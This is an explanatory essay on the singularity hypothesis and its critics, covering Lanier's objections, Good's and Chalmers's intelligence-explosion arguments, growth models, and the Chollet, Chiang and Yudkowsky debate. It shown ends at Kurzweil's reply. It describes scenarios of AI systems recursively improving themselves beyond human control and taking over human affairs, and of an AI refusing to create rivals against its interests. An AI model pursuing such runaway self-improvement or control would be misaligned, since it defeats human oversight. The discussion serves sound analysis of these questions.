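# The Singularity Hypothesis and Its Sceptics: Jaron Lanier and Others on Self-Improving Software, Predicted Dates and Mind Uploading

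## The singularity story and its four claims

The singularity hypothesis is the prediction that machines will design better machines in ever shorter cycles, until machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or direct. The singularity is the predicted time when that happens. Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist, has argued against the idea since 2000 and also wrote one of its clearest short summaries.

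*Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, retells a story that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. In the story, about twenty or thirty years into the twenty-first century, computers and robots become able to build copies of themselves, and intelligent software makes each copy a little better than its original. Because of these improvements, the second generation builds a third in less time. Later generations are smarter and arrive sooner. People may think they are in control until the rate of improvement climbs so steeply that superintelligent robots, far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, suddenly rule the Earth.

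Minsky's version ends there, as Lanier reports it. In other versions the robots are microscopic and eat the planet, or the internet comes alive and organizes all connected machines into an army. Humans might then live forever in virtual reality, because the resulting global brain could easily hold everyone's consciousness. Lanier opposed these ideas and published his account about 25 years after the dinners, so the wording is his. Minsky did write about the subject himself. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list a 1984 work of his among earlier discussions of the "intelligence explosion", a process in which a system improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability.

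The story runs engineering, politics and the philosophy of mind together. Pulled apart, it makes four claims:

1. Machines can improve their successors. An AI system does the work of building a better AI system, and the better one does the next round. This is recursive self-improvement.
2. The process speeds up without a brake. Each round takes less time than the one before, and no shortage or growing difficulty stretches the rounds out again before people are far behind.
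3. It leads to control over people. The machines end up running human affairs, whether or not anyone intended it.
4. Human minds can move into the network and go on living there.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject the others. If machines improved their successors for a century at a steady or slowing pace, the first claim would be true and the second false. Machines could gain control without any acceleration if people gradually handed decisions over to them. People might also stay in charge of far more intelligent machines if they kept control of the power supply and the law. Whether minds can be moved depends on what a mind is, which faster robots would not settle, and on whether anyone can copy a brain in enough detail.

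### Where the idea came from

Lanier credits the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the digital computer, with proposing the singularity. The usual evidence is a single sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and everyday life were changing faster and faster. The two men thought this seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0.

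Ulam's sentence supports less than Lanier takes from it. It concerns technology in general and does not mention superhuman intelligence or machines that build machines. It also does not settle whether Ulam or von Neumann supplied the word "singularity". Von Neumann's writing from those years fits the broader reading. *Can We Survive Technology?*, his 1955 essay, argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run out of the geographical and political room that had kept it safe.

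A lecture that von Neumann gave in Illinois in December 1949 better supports Lanier's attribution. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, since it must contain a full description of the product and rules for assembling it. Complexity should therefore fall with every generation, yet living things have descended from far simpler ones. To resolve this puzzle, he imagined an automaton floating in an unlimited supply of elementary parts, of perhaps a dozen kinds. One unit builds whatever a coded description specifies, another copies descriptions, and a controller switches between the two. Given a description of itself, the whole automaton can reproduce.

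Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical size for automata, which he guessed was millions of parts. Automata below that size can only make simpler ones, while those above it can make others more complex and more capable than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". This is recognisably the first claim in Minsky's story, made some thirty years earlier. But von Neumann described rising complexity and gave no reason to expect the intervals between generations to shrink. His machines also did not understand their own design. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he was looking for the logical requirements for evolution through inherited variation.

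The statistician I. J. Good took the step from construction to intelligence. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and guessed that the first of them would use vast artificial neural circuitry. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from this second paper. Good also wrote there that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that retellings often omit.

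Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's argument with Ulam's term. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first printed piece on the singularity to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He gave a fuller statement ten years later at a NASA symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He listed four ways it might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, he expected intelligence to create greater intelligence on ever shorter time scales, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". A singularity in Vinge's sense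 therefore need not begin with a self-improving machine, although most later writers have argued about that route.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was another keynote speaker at that symposium, according to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993). His 1988 book *Mind Children* had already introduced the fourth claim. Moravec wrote of a "postbiological world dominated by self-improving, thinking machines", and a review in Kirkus Reviews (1988) noted his suggestion that robotic copies of our minds could give us a sort of immortality. The reviewer also assured readers that the robots would not take over. That is hard to reconcile with "dominated", but it shows that a reader in 1988 could find the idea of copied minds in the book without also finding a prediction of a robot takeover.

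Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to a wide public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted the singularity for 2045. His version emphasises the merger of people and machines. Scientific American's *The Wisdom of the Hive* summarises the hypothesis of Kurzweil and others as technology advancing until humans and machines essentially become one. So "the singularity" has meant at least three things: a break in history caused by technology at large, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and the fusion of people with their machines. An argument against one of these may not refute the other two.

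### Jaron Lanier and the six beliefs

Lanier is a virtual reality pioneer and musician who founded and ran the company VPL. He was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative in 2000 and joined Microsoft in 2006. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) addressed many of his own friends and colleagues, and described himself as inside the digital revolution but outside its dogma. It is only half a manifesto because it contains his objections and omits the half that would have described the computer culture he likes.

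He called the dogma cybernetic totalism. Cybernetics, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the word, is the study of control by feedback, with the thermostat as the standard example. Lanier thought it a great metaphor. What he objected to was treating it as the only one. He listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
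3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance.
4. What Darwin described in biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which Lanier uses loosely for falling computing cost) will speed up the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
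6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and fast-improving computers will soon overwhelm everything else, people included. Life as a human afterwards will be impossible, or unlike anything we can now know.

The sixth belief is the singularity, and Lanier asked readers to judge his case against it separately from his "admittedly provocative" positions on the other five. His main complaint about it is practical. He says believers have confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which behave differently. Someone who thinks that a person is nothing but information could fully accept that complaint.

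The separation is less clean than he makes it sound. Lanier also wrote that the sixth belief seems to follow inevitably from the outlook of thinkers such as Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett, and that people must accept the first five before they accept it. That would make the philosophy important, but the four claims don't depend on most of it. Machines could improve their successors, accelerate and take control whatever the truth about subjective experience. Only the claim about moving minds into a network depends on whether a person is a pattern. The fifth belief is almost entirely a statement about engineering, and Lanier's practical case against the sixth rests largely on denying it.

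In his 2010 book, Lanier compares the singularity with the Rapture, the belief among some American evangelicals that God will shortly lift the virtuous to heaven. His tone can hide it, but in the same passage he concedes that something of the kind might be true over thousands or millions of years, and he even hopes that humanity will pass beyond its present condition. He objects to people who expect it soon and therefore stop designing technology to serve those now alive. The comparison criticises how people hold the belief and has no bearing on whether any of the four claims is correct.

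### Hardware, software and the shapes of growth

Hardware is the physical machine, including its chips, memory and cables. Software is the instructions and data that determine what the machine does. The famous trend lines of computing mostly describe hardware, but every version of the singularity story also requires better software.

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In 2000 Lanier put the doubling time of computing speed for a given cost at about a year and a half, and estimated that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. His arithmetic is right, since 30 years contain 20 such periods and 20 doublings multiply the starting speed by 1,048,576. If speed had instead risen by one unit every year and a half from a starting value of one, it would have reached 21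 after 30 years.

Minsky's story needs more than exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays fixed and no particular date stands out, however large the numbers get. In the story, the time each generation of robots takes to build the next shrinks. Suppose the first generation takes two years, and every later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years, so in theory infinitely many generations fit in before a fixed date. The suddenness comes from these shrinking intervals, and anything that keeps them from shrinking removes it.

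Growth in a world with limits often follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. The simplest form is the logistic equation, dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K), in which x is the quantity that grows, g its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, and it falls towards zero as x approaches K. It is almost impossible to distinguish the early part of an S-curve from a true exponential using the data alone, so forecasters need some independent reason to expect a ceiling, or to expect none. Vinge himself gave a possible reason to expect one when he wrote that, if people proved unable to automate the design work behind better hardware, the performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come.

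### How a present-day AI model works

The AI systems of the 2020s do not much resemble Minsky's robots. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers usually add a second stage, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass a test, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The finished weights are software, although nobody wrote them line by line. Both stages use a lot of compute, meaning the computing power used to train,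 test or run AI systems.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. To turn it into an AI agent, developers write an ordinary program that gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a code editor and a browser. The model still only produces text, but its output names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or some limit stops it, which can take hours.

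An agent of this kind does not usually rewrite its own weights. When it contributes to better AI, it writes code, runs experiments or prepares training material for a later model, which a developer must then train on many chips. Unlike the robot in Minsky's story, which builds its successor by itself, a present-day agent does one part of a process that also depends on a company's staff, data and budget and on the factories that make its hardware. Any of these can determine how quickly the next model is built.

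## How self-improvement could run away, and whether a mind can raise its own intelligence

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

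Much of this follows from the definition. If people build a machine that surpasses them at design, it can design a second machine better than anything they could have designed, including the first. But the definition only compares machines with people. It doesn't establish how much better the third machine will be than the second, or the fourth than the third, so the gains could dwindle.

In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 essay in The New Yorker, the science-fiction author Ted Chiang objects to an earlier step in Good's argument. He compares Good's reasoning with Anselm's ontological argument, the medieval attempt to prove that God exists from a definition of God. Defining an ultraintelligent machine gives no reason to think that people can build one. This objection is fair, and it leaves Good with a conditional claim about what would happen if somebody did. Chiang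 doubts that anyone could prove an intelligence explosion impossible, but he argues that believers have not justified their belief in one.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, complained that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk. The definitions are in the paper.) The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, each of which holds only "absent defeaters":

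1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timeline than the one in Minsky's story. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

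Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. At this stage he judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether the system would be conscious. He concedes that every route to AI had so far proved surprisingly hard.

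His step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, since even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning program or extend the training. Present-day models come from this kind of method, so the step from AI to AI+ looks easier to defend now than it did in 2010.

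The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's argument with a missing assumption added, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and thinks more depends on it than on any other assumption. If each machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation passes a hundred times the starting level. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain might make possible a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would still build a better one, as Good said, but there would be no explosion, because the total improvement would level off at about 21 percent.

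Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. One famous success doesn't show how much an extra 10 percent of ability improves what someone can design, let alone that the improvement stays the same at higher levels. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

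Measurement is also a problem, because "ten percent more intelligent" only means something on a suitable scale. Chalmers admits that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. For example, replacing each score with its logarithm turns equal percentage gains into equal additions, which get smaller and smaller in percentage terms.

Chalmers avoids assuming that "intelligence" names a single thing by talking about particular abilities, such as programming. If systems that are better at programming are proportionately better at making systems that program well, then programming ability can explode. Other abilities will rise with it to the extent that they correlate with it. This claim is easier to test than one about intelligence in general, but it is also weaker, because a machine might become extraordinarily good at programming and remain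 mediocre at running a laboratory or settling a dispute. Chalmers replies that the machine would only have to be good at creating systems that have those other abilities. He treats the strength of the correlation as an open question.

### What counts as a defeater

Some defeaters, or obstacles to an intelligence explosion, are circumstances such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People might ban the research or lose interest in it, and an AI+ (an AI more intelligent than humans) might decline to create successors because its designers made it that way or because it judged a more intelligent rival to be against its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent an explosion. He adds that if the first AI+ strongly values creating more intelligent systems, that may be enough to start the process, whereas a later AI+ with the same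 values might have to overcome other AI+ systems that want to stop it.

Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his argument would then amount to little more than the claim that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. But in a footnote he grants that a lack of resources could be classed either way. If an AI system knows how to build a better one but has no chips to train it on, it could be described as having a capacity it cannot use, which would make the shortage a defeater, or as lacking the capacity. Chalmers says the choice does not matter for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, because present-day AI agents depend on hardware, data and money that other people control. Anyone who counts all such shortages as defeaters can accept his conclusion and still expect nothing dramatic to happen.

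### A formula for the feedback

To find out how fast the process would go, we need to set the help that a better machine gives against the difficulty of the next improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did this with a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first people supply nearly all the optimization power. Once the system does much of the work of improving itself, each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next. Recalcitrance may rise at the same time, for instance if designers make the easy improvements first.

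Let A stand for the system's capability, and suppose that optimization power grows in proportion to A<sup>p</sup> and recalcitrance in proportion to A<sup>q</sup>. Dividing one by the other gives

dA/dt = cA<sup>k</sup>, with k = p − q

where dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent k is what people are really disagreeing about when they argue over an intelligence explosion. If A begins at 1, the solution is A = [1 + (1 − k)ct]<sup>1/(1−k)</sup>, except when k is exactly 1, where it is A = e<sup>ct</sup>. With c = 0.5 a year, capability develops like this:

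| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When k is 0.5, the machine improves at an increasing speed, from 0.5 units a year at the start to 1 unit a year after four years, but each doubling takes longer than the last: about 1.7 years, then 2.3, then 3.3. When k is 1, growth is exponential, and capability doubles every 1.4 years for as long as the formula holds. When k is 1.5, the doublings take about 1.2 years, then 0.8, then 0.6, and they shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

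After one year the three columns are almost the same, so nobody could tell from a year of slightly noisy measurements which one described the world.

An exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee sudden growth. The formula reaches infinity after 1/((k − 1)c) years. With the same c, that is 20 years if k is 1.1 and 200 years if k is 1.01. No real machine becomes infinitely capable. Chalmers points out that physics limits speed and energy, though he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits. The formula must therefore break down before it reaches infinity, and it matters a great deal whether that happens at twice human ability or at a million times.

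Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, approached the same problem through nuclear physics. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for the possibility of an explosion for many years. His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The important quantity there was the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. (Yudkowsky also writes it as k, but it is a different quantity from the exponent above.)

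In Fermi's reactor, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and the reaction would have died away without them. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The speed of self-improvement likewise depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds. An AI system that improves by rewriting its software could finish a round quickly, but a round would take years if each improvement had to wait for a new chip factory.

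Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", most problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so the return grows only as the logarithm of the work. A million units of work would then return 6 units, using base 10, and putting those 6 back in would raise the return to about 6.000003. In the "intelligence combustion", AI systems take over more and more of the economy's mental work, and growth gradually speeds up. In the "intelligence explosion", a system improves itself on a short cycle with large returns. He takes the explosion seriously mainly because people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, and an AI system could do the equivalent.

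Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that large gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder to reach. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls that summary incredibly oversimplified, and natural selection is a different process from engineering. He treats the size of the returns as an open problem. Evidence about the exponent has to come from records of actual research, and its value can't be derived from Good's or Chalmers's reasoning.

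### Ever faster, with or without a final date

Chalmers traces the argument from halving generation times to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. If successive generations take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers also quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the calendar time they need for their next two years of work, first to one year, then to six months, then to three.

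Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the other way round. If each generation were both twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both exceed any finite level within four years.

That depends on the halving. If the generations instead took 2, 1, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅓ years, and so on, each time being 2 divided by the number of the generation, the times would still shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit. The third and fourth generations together take more than a year, since each takes at least half a year. The next four take at least another year, since each takes at least a quarter of a year, and the eight after that take at least another, since each takes at least an eighth. Every further group, with twice as many generations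 as the one before, also adds at least a year.

Even on that schedule, a thousand generations take about 15 years and a million take about 29. If each generation were 10 percent better than the one before, capability after 15 years would be about 10<sup>41</sup> times what it was at the start. The lack of a singularity in the mathematical sense is therefore not reassuring, because people living through those years would not notice the difference.

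Exponential growth need not be explosive. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that that quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. Someone who has shown that growth accelerates still needs to argue for the discontinuity, using actual growth rates.

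### Can a mind make a better mind?

This assumes that an intelligent system can use its intelligence to produce more intelligence. Chiang thinks our own experience counts against that. He uses IQ because believers in an explosion tend to assume that a single number can describe intelligence. On their view, a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone from 300 to 350, that person could manage the harder step from 350 to 400, and so on. If so, people should already be able to manage the easier steps lower down. Yet plenty of people have IQs of 130, and some have 160, and none of them has found out how to raise another person from 70 to 100.

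The software engineer François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, made a related point in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they do not. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), objecting that human brains are all nearly alike. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size or ten thousand times as fast, so we can learn little from the modest differences between people about what a very different kind of mind could do. It would likewise have been wrong to conclude that no human could reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee had never built a rocket.

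This is a good answer to Chollet's point about exceptional people.

Chiang's point needs a different answer, because he asks why nobody can improve a mind even at the low end of intelligence. The most likely reason is that nobody can copy a brain, change the copy, test it and discard it if the change fails, as developers routinely do with software. Developers have access to a model's weights but can't simply read them to see how it works. They don't need to, because they can change the training program and train another model.

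A designer does not have to be good at a task to build something that excels at it. MIRI's reply gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed every human player. No person could have rediscovered the art of Go alone and then beaten the masters. The example refutes any general rule that people cannot make something better than themselves, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play a game with very little time and computing power, while a new idea for training a model may take weeks and many chips to test.

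Chiang's other example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces very fast programs, and translates it with an old, poor compiler. The result runs slowly, but the programs it produces are fast. If it then translates its own source code, the new copy both runs fast and produces fast programs. A third round changes nothing, because the compiler can only use the techniques for making programs faster that are already in its source code, and the second round applied them all.

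A compiler can improve itself once and then stop. It doesn't search for new ideas, whereas an AI agent can propose changes, run experiments and keep what works. The agent might also run out of improvements after a few rounds. Chiang is still right that applying a program to itself is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his account, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

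MIRI's strongest point is that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and our world is not one of those. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule for predicting tosses of a coin with unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next toss will be heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts a 73 percent chance of heads. A person is more general still, and will notice a strict alternation of heads and tails that Laplace's rule misses. Some methods can therefore be more general than others in our world, and the theorem does not prevent a method from being more general than a person.

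Chollet's argument that a mind needs experience is partly right. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and from this he concluded that nobody can raise intelligence merely by adjusting a brain. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is necessary but asks why it should take thirty years and not three days. Neither offers a measurement. Three days was enough for a game that a computer can simulate, but faster thinking will not shorten the wait by much when the experience has to come from a clinical trial or a factory.

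### Civilization as the thing that improves

Chollet's most durable objection is that no single brain created AI or could have done so. Human problem-solving, he wrote, resides mostly in books, computers, mathematics and institutions, which have been improving one another for a very long time. He expected AI systems to join this process without changing its character. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artifacts. Chiang likewise credits the present technological explosion to billions of people who use cognitive tools.

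Chollet went further and claimed that this collective process yields only linear progress, because some part of the system always becomes a bottleneck. MIRI's reply cites world economic output, which has grown roughly exponentially. This is a counterexample to linear progress as a general law, but it doesn't establish an explosion, since exponential growth corresponds to an exponent of 1. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that scientific progress has been steady in recent decades. He blames human bureaucracies, but gives no evidence for this in the reply. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, disagrees with Chollet and argues that science has been accelerating because its results keep producing better research tools.

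Even Yudkowsky's own estimates include bottlenecks. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, without new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast might speed them up by a factor of 5 at most. A fiftyfold acceleration would still transform the world, but both estimates imply that most of the extra speed would be wasted while slower parts of the research caught up.

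Barak also argues that if civilization's progress depends on many minds, a computer that could simulate a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery without any single genius. The size of the gain depends on how well many minds work together, and one of Yudkowsky's examples suggests they may do so poorly. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to the slowness of human speech. Software copies might exchange results much faster than people can talk, but they would still have to divide up the work and agree on what to try next.

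## Lanier's objection that software does not improve as hardware does

Lanier's practical objection to the singularity is that the feedback loop needs steadily improving software, which programmers in 2000 had no record of producing. Chips had improved exponentially for decades, but the programs that ran on them still crashed, kept users waiting and cost a great deal to change. Lanier called this the "Great Shame" of computer science.

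### The argument of 2000

He made the case in pieces, scattered through his replies to the six beliefs. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Someone has to write the software that starts the process. A computer cannot design its successor until it has a program capable of design, and Lanier thought people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could write one.
2. Faster chips do not fill the gap, because a faster processor only runs the same program sooner. Lanier saw something like a reverse Moore's law, in which programs became slower and more bloated until they used up whatever speed and memory the new machines offered.
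3. Large programs are brittle. Brittleness is his word for the tendency of software to fail outright when something in it or around it changes slightly. A bridge with one loose bolt still stands, but one wrong character can stop a program.
4. Old code locks in. Lock-in is the state in which old software is hard to change because so much else depends on it. The larger a program gets, the more of it consists of code that somebody wrote earlier for another purpose, and the more time goes into making the pieces fit. Planning ahead for future programmers is slow and expensive, so programmers in a hurry leave them a harder job.
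5. Many algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving a problem) take much more than twice as long when the problem is twice as large.
6. Evolution had not helped. Some researchers hoped to avoid writing software by breeding it, with a computer that varies many programs, keeps those that score best and repeats. Lanier enjoyed taking part in this work. After more than a decade he saw some impressive isolated results, but nothing that made software in general any better.
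7. Layers that change fast cannot change much. Germs become resistant to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write an applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, in very little time, but it will look much like other quickly written applets.

Lanier used the last point against colleagues who hoped that a neural network running on Linux, an ordinary operating system, would grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote Linux.

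His conclusion is narrower than his rhetoric. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome all these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", which leaves room for someone to find a new method. He also admitted he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

Some of Lanier's pessimism came from experience. *Artificial Stupidity*, Cave's interview with him from that period, reports that he spent much of his twenties trying to make software that was not brittle. "I ultimately didn't pull it off," he told Cave. His own virtual reality programs often crashed.

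### The indexing program

Lanier had an example for people who don't program. Around 1990 he owned a laptop with a program that indexed all his files so that he could search them by content. Indexing took about an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was faster and larger in every respect, but indexing took all night.

To see how a faster computer can take longer, suppose a program compares every file with every other. For n files that means n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 1,000 files need 499,500 and 2,000 files need 1,999,000, about four times as many. The work grows roughly as n². Now suppose that processor speed and the number of files both double every year and a half, and that the job takes an hour at the start:

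| Years | Speed and number of files | Time if work grows as n | Time if work grows as n² | Files an hour allows if work grows as n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1× |
| 3 | 4× | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2× |
| 6 | 16× | 1 hour | 16 hours | 4× |
| 9 | 64× | 1 hour | 64 hours | 8× |

After nine years the machine is 64 times as fast and the job takes nearly three days. But the last column shows that someone who allows the program one hour can still compare twice as many files every three years. If the program's work grew as n, it could handle twice as many every year and a half. So work that grows as n² makes exponential progress half as fast but does not stop it.

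Other problems grow much faster. If a program has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. A processor twice as fast can handle only one more choice in the same time, and six doublings over nine years allow six more. Exponential improvement in hardware therefore produces only linear improvement in what the program can do. Lanier was right that the work required by some problems grows this steeply, but he did not show that designing a better AI system is one of them.

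The actual trouble with his indexing program was that hard disks had grown faster than the connections that carried data from them, so a fast processor had to wait for data. Lanier called this "messy" scaling and compared it to gridlock on a badly planned road. It can happen in any process whose parts improve at different rates, however clever the algorithm.

### A planet of helpdesks

Lanier expected "a planet of helpdesks" if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre. After another twenty or thirty years of Moore's law, maintaining the computers would occupy almost every living person. He was partly joking, and he liked the idea of full employment. The scenario is still a serious alternative to Minsky's story, because machines that need constant human repair cannot build their successors without us.

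Lanier asked, but did not answer, whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or whether the difficulty is part of software itself. He wrote that if the singularity scenarios have any credibility, this is the most important question there is about the future of mankind. If human haste and forgetfulness are to blame, a tireless machine could write good software and start the loop of self-improvement, but if the difficulty is intrinsic, a superintelligent programmer would run into it too.

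Lanier offered what he called metaphorical support for the second answer. If we think of species as programs, nature seems to have a software crisis too, since evolution has always been very slow, perhaps because it takes so long to find a change to a complicated organism that leaves it alive. But programmers can read their code and plan a repair that involves several changes at once. Natural selection can do neither, so we can learn little from the comparison about what a good programmer could achieve.

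### Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism". He argued that an engineer who works every day on a problem's difficulties can fail to notice how fast the whole field is moving.

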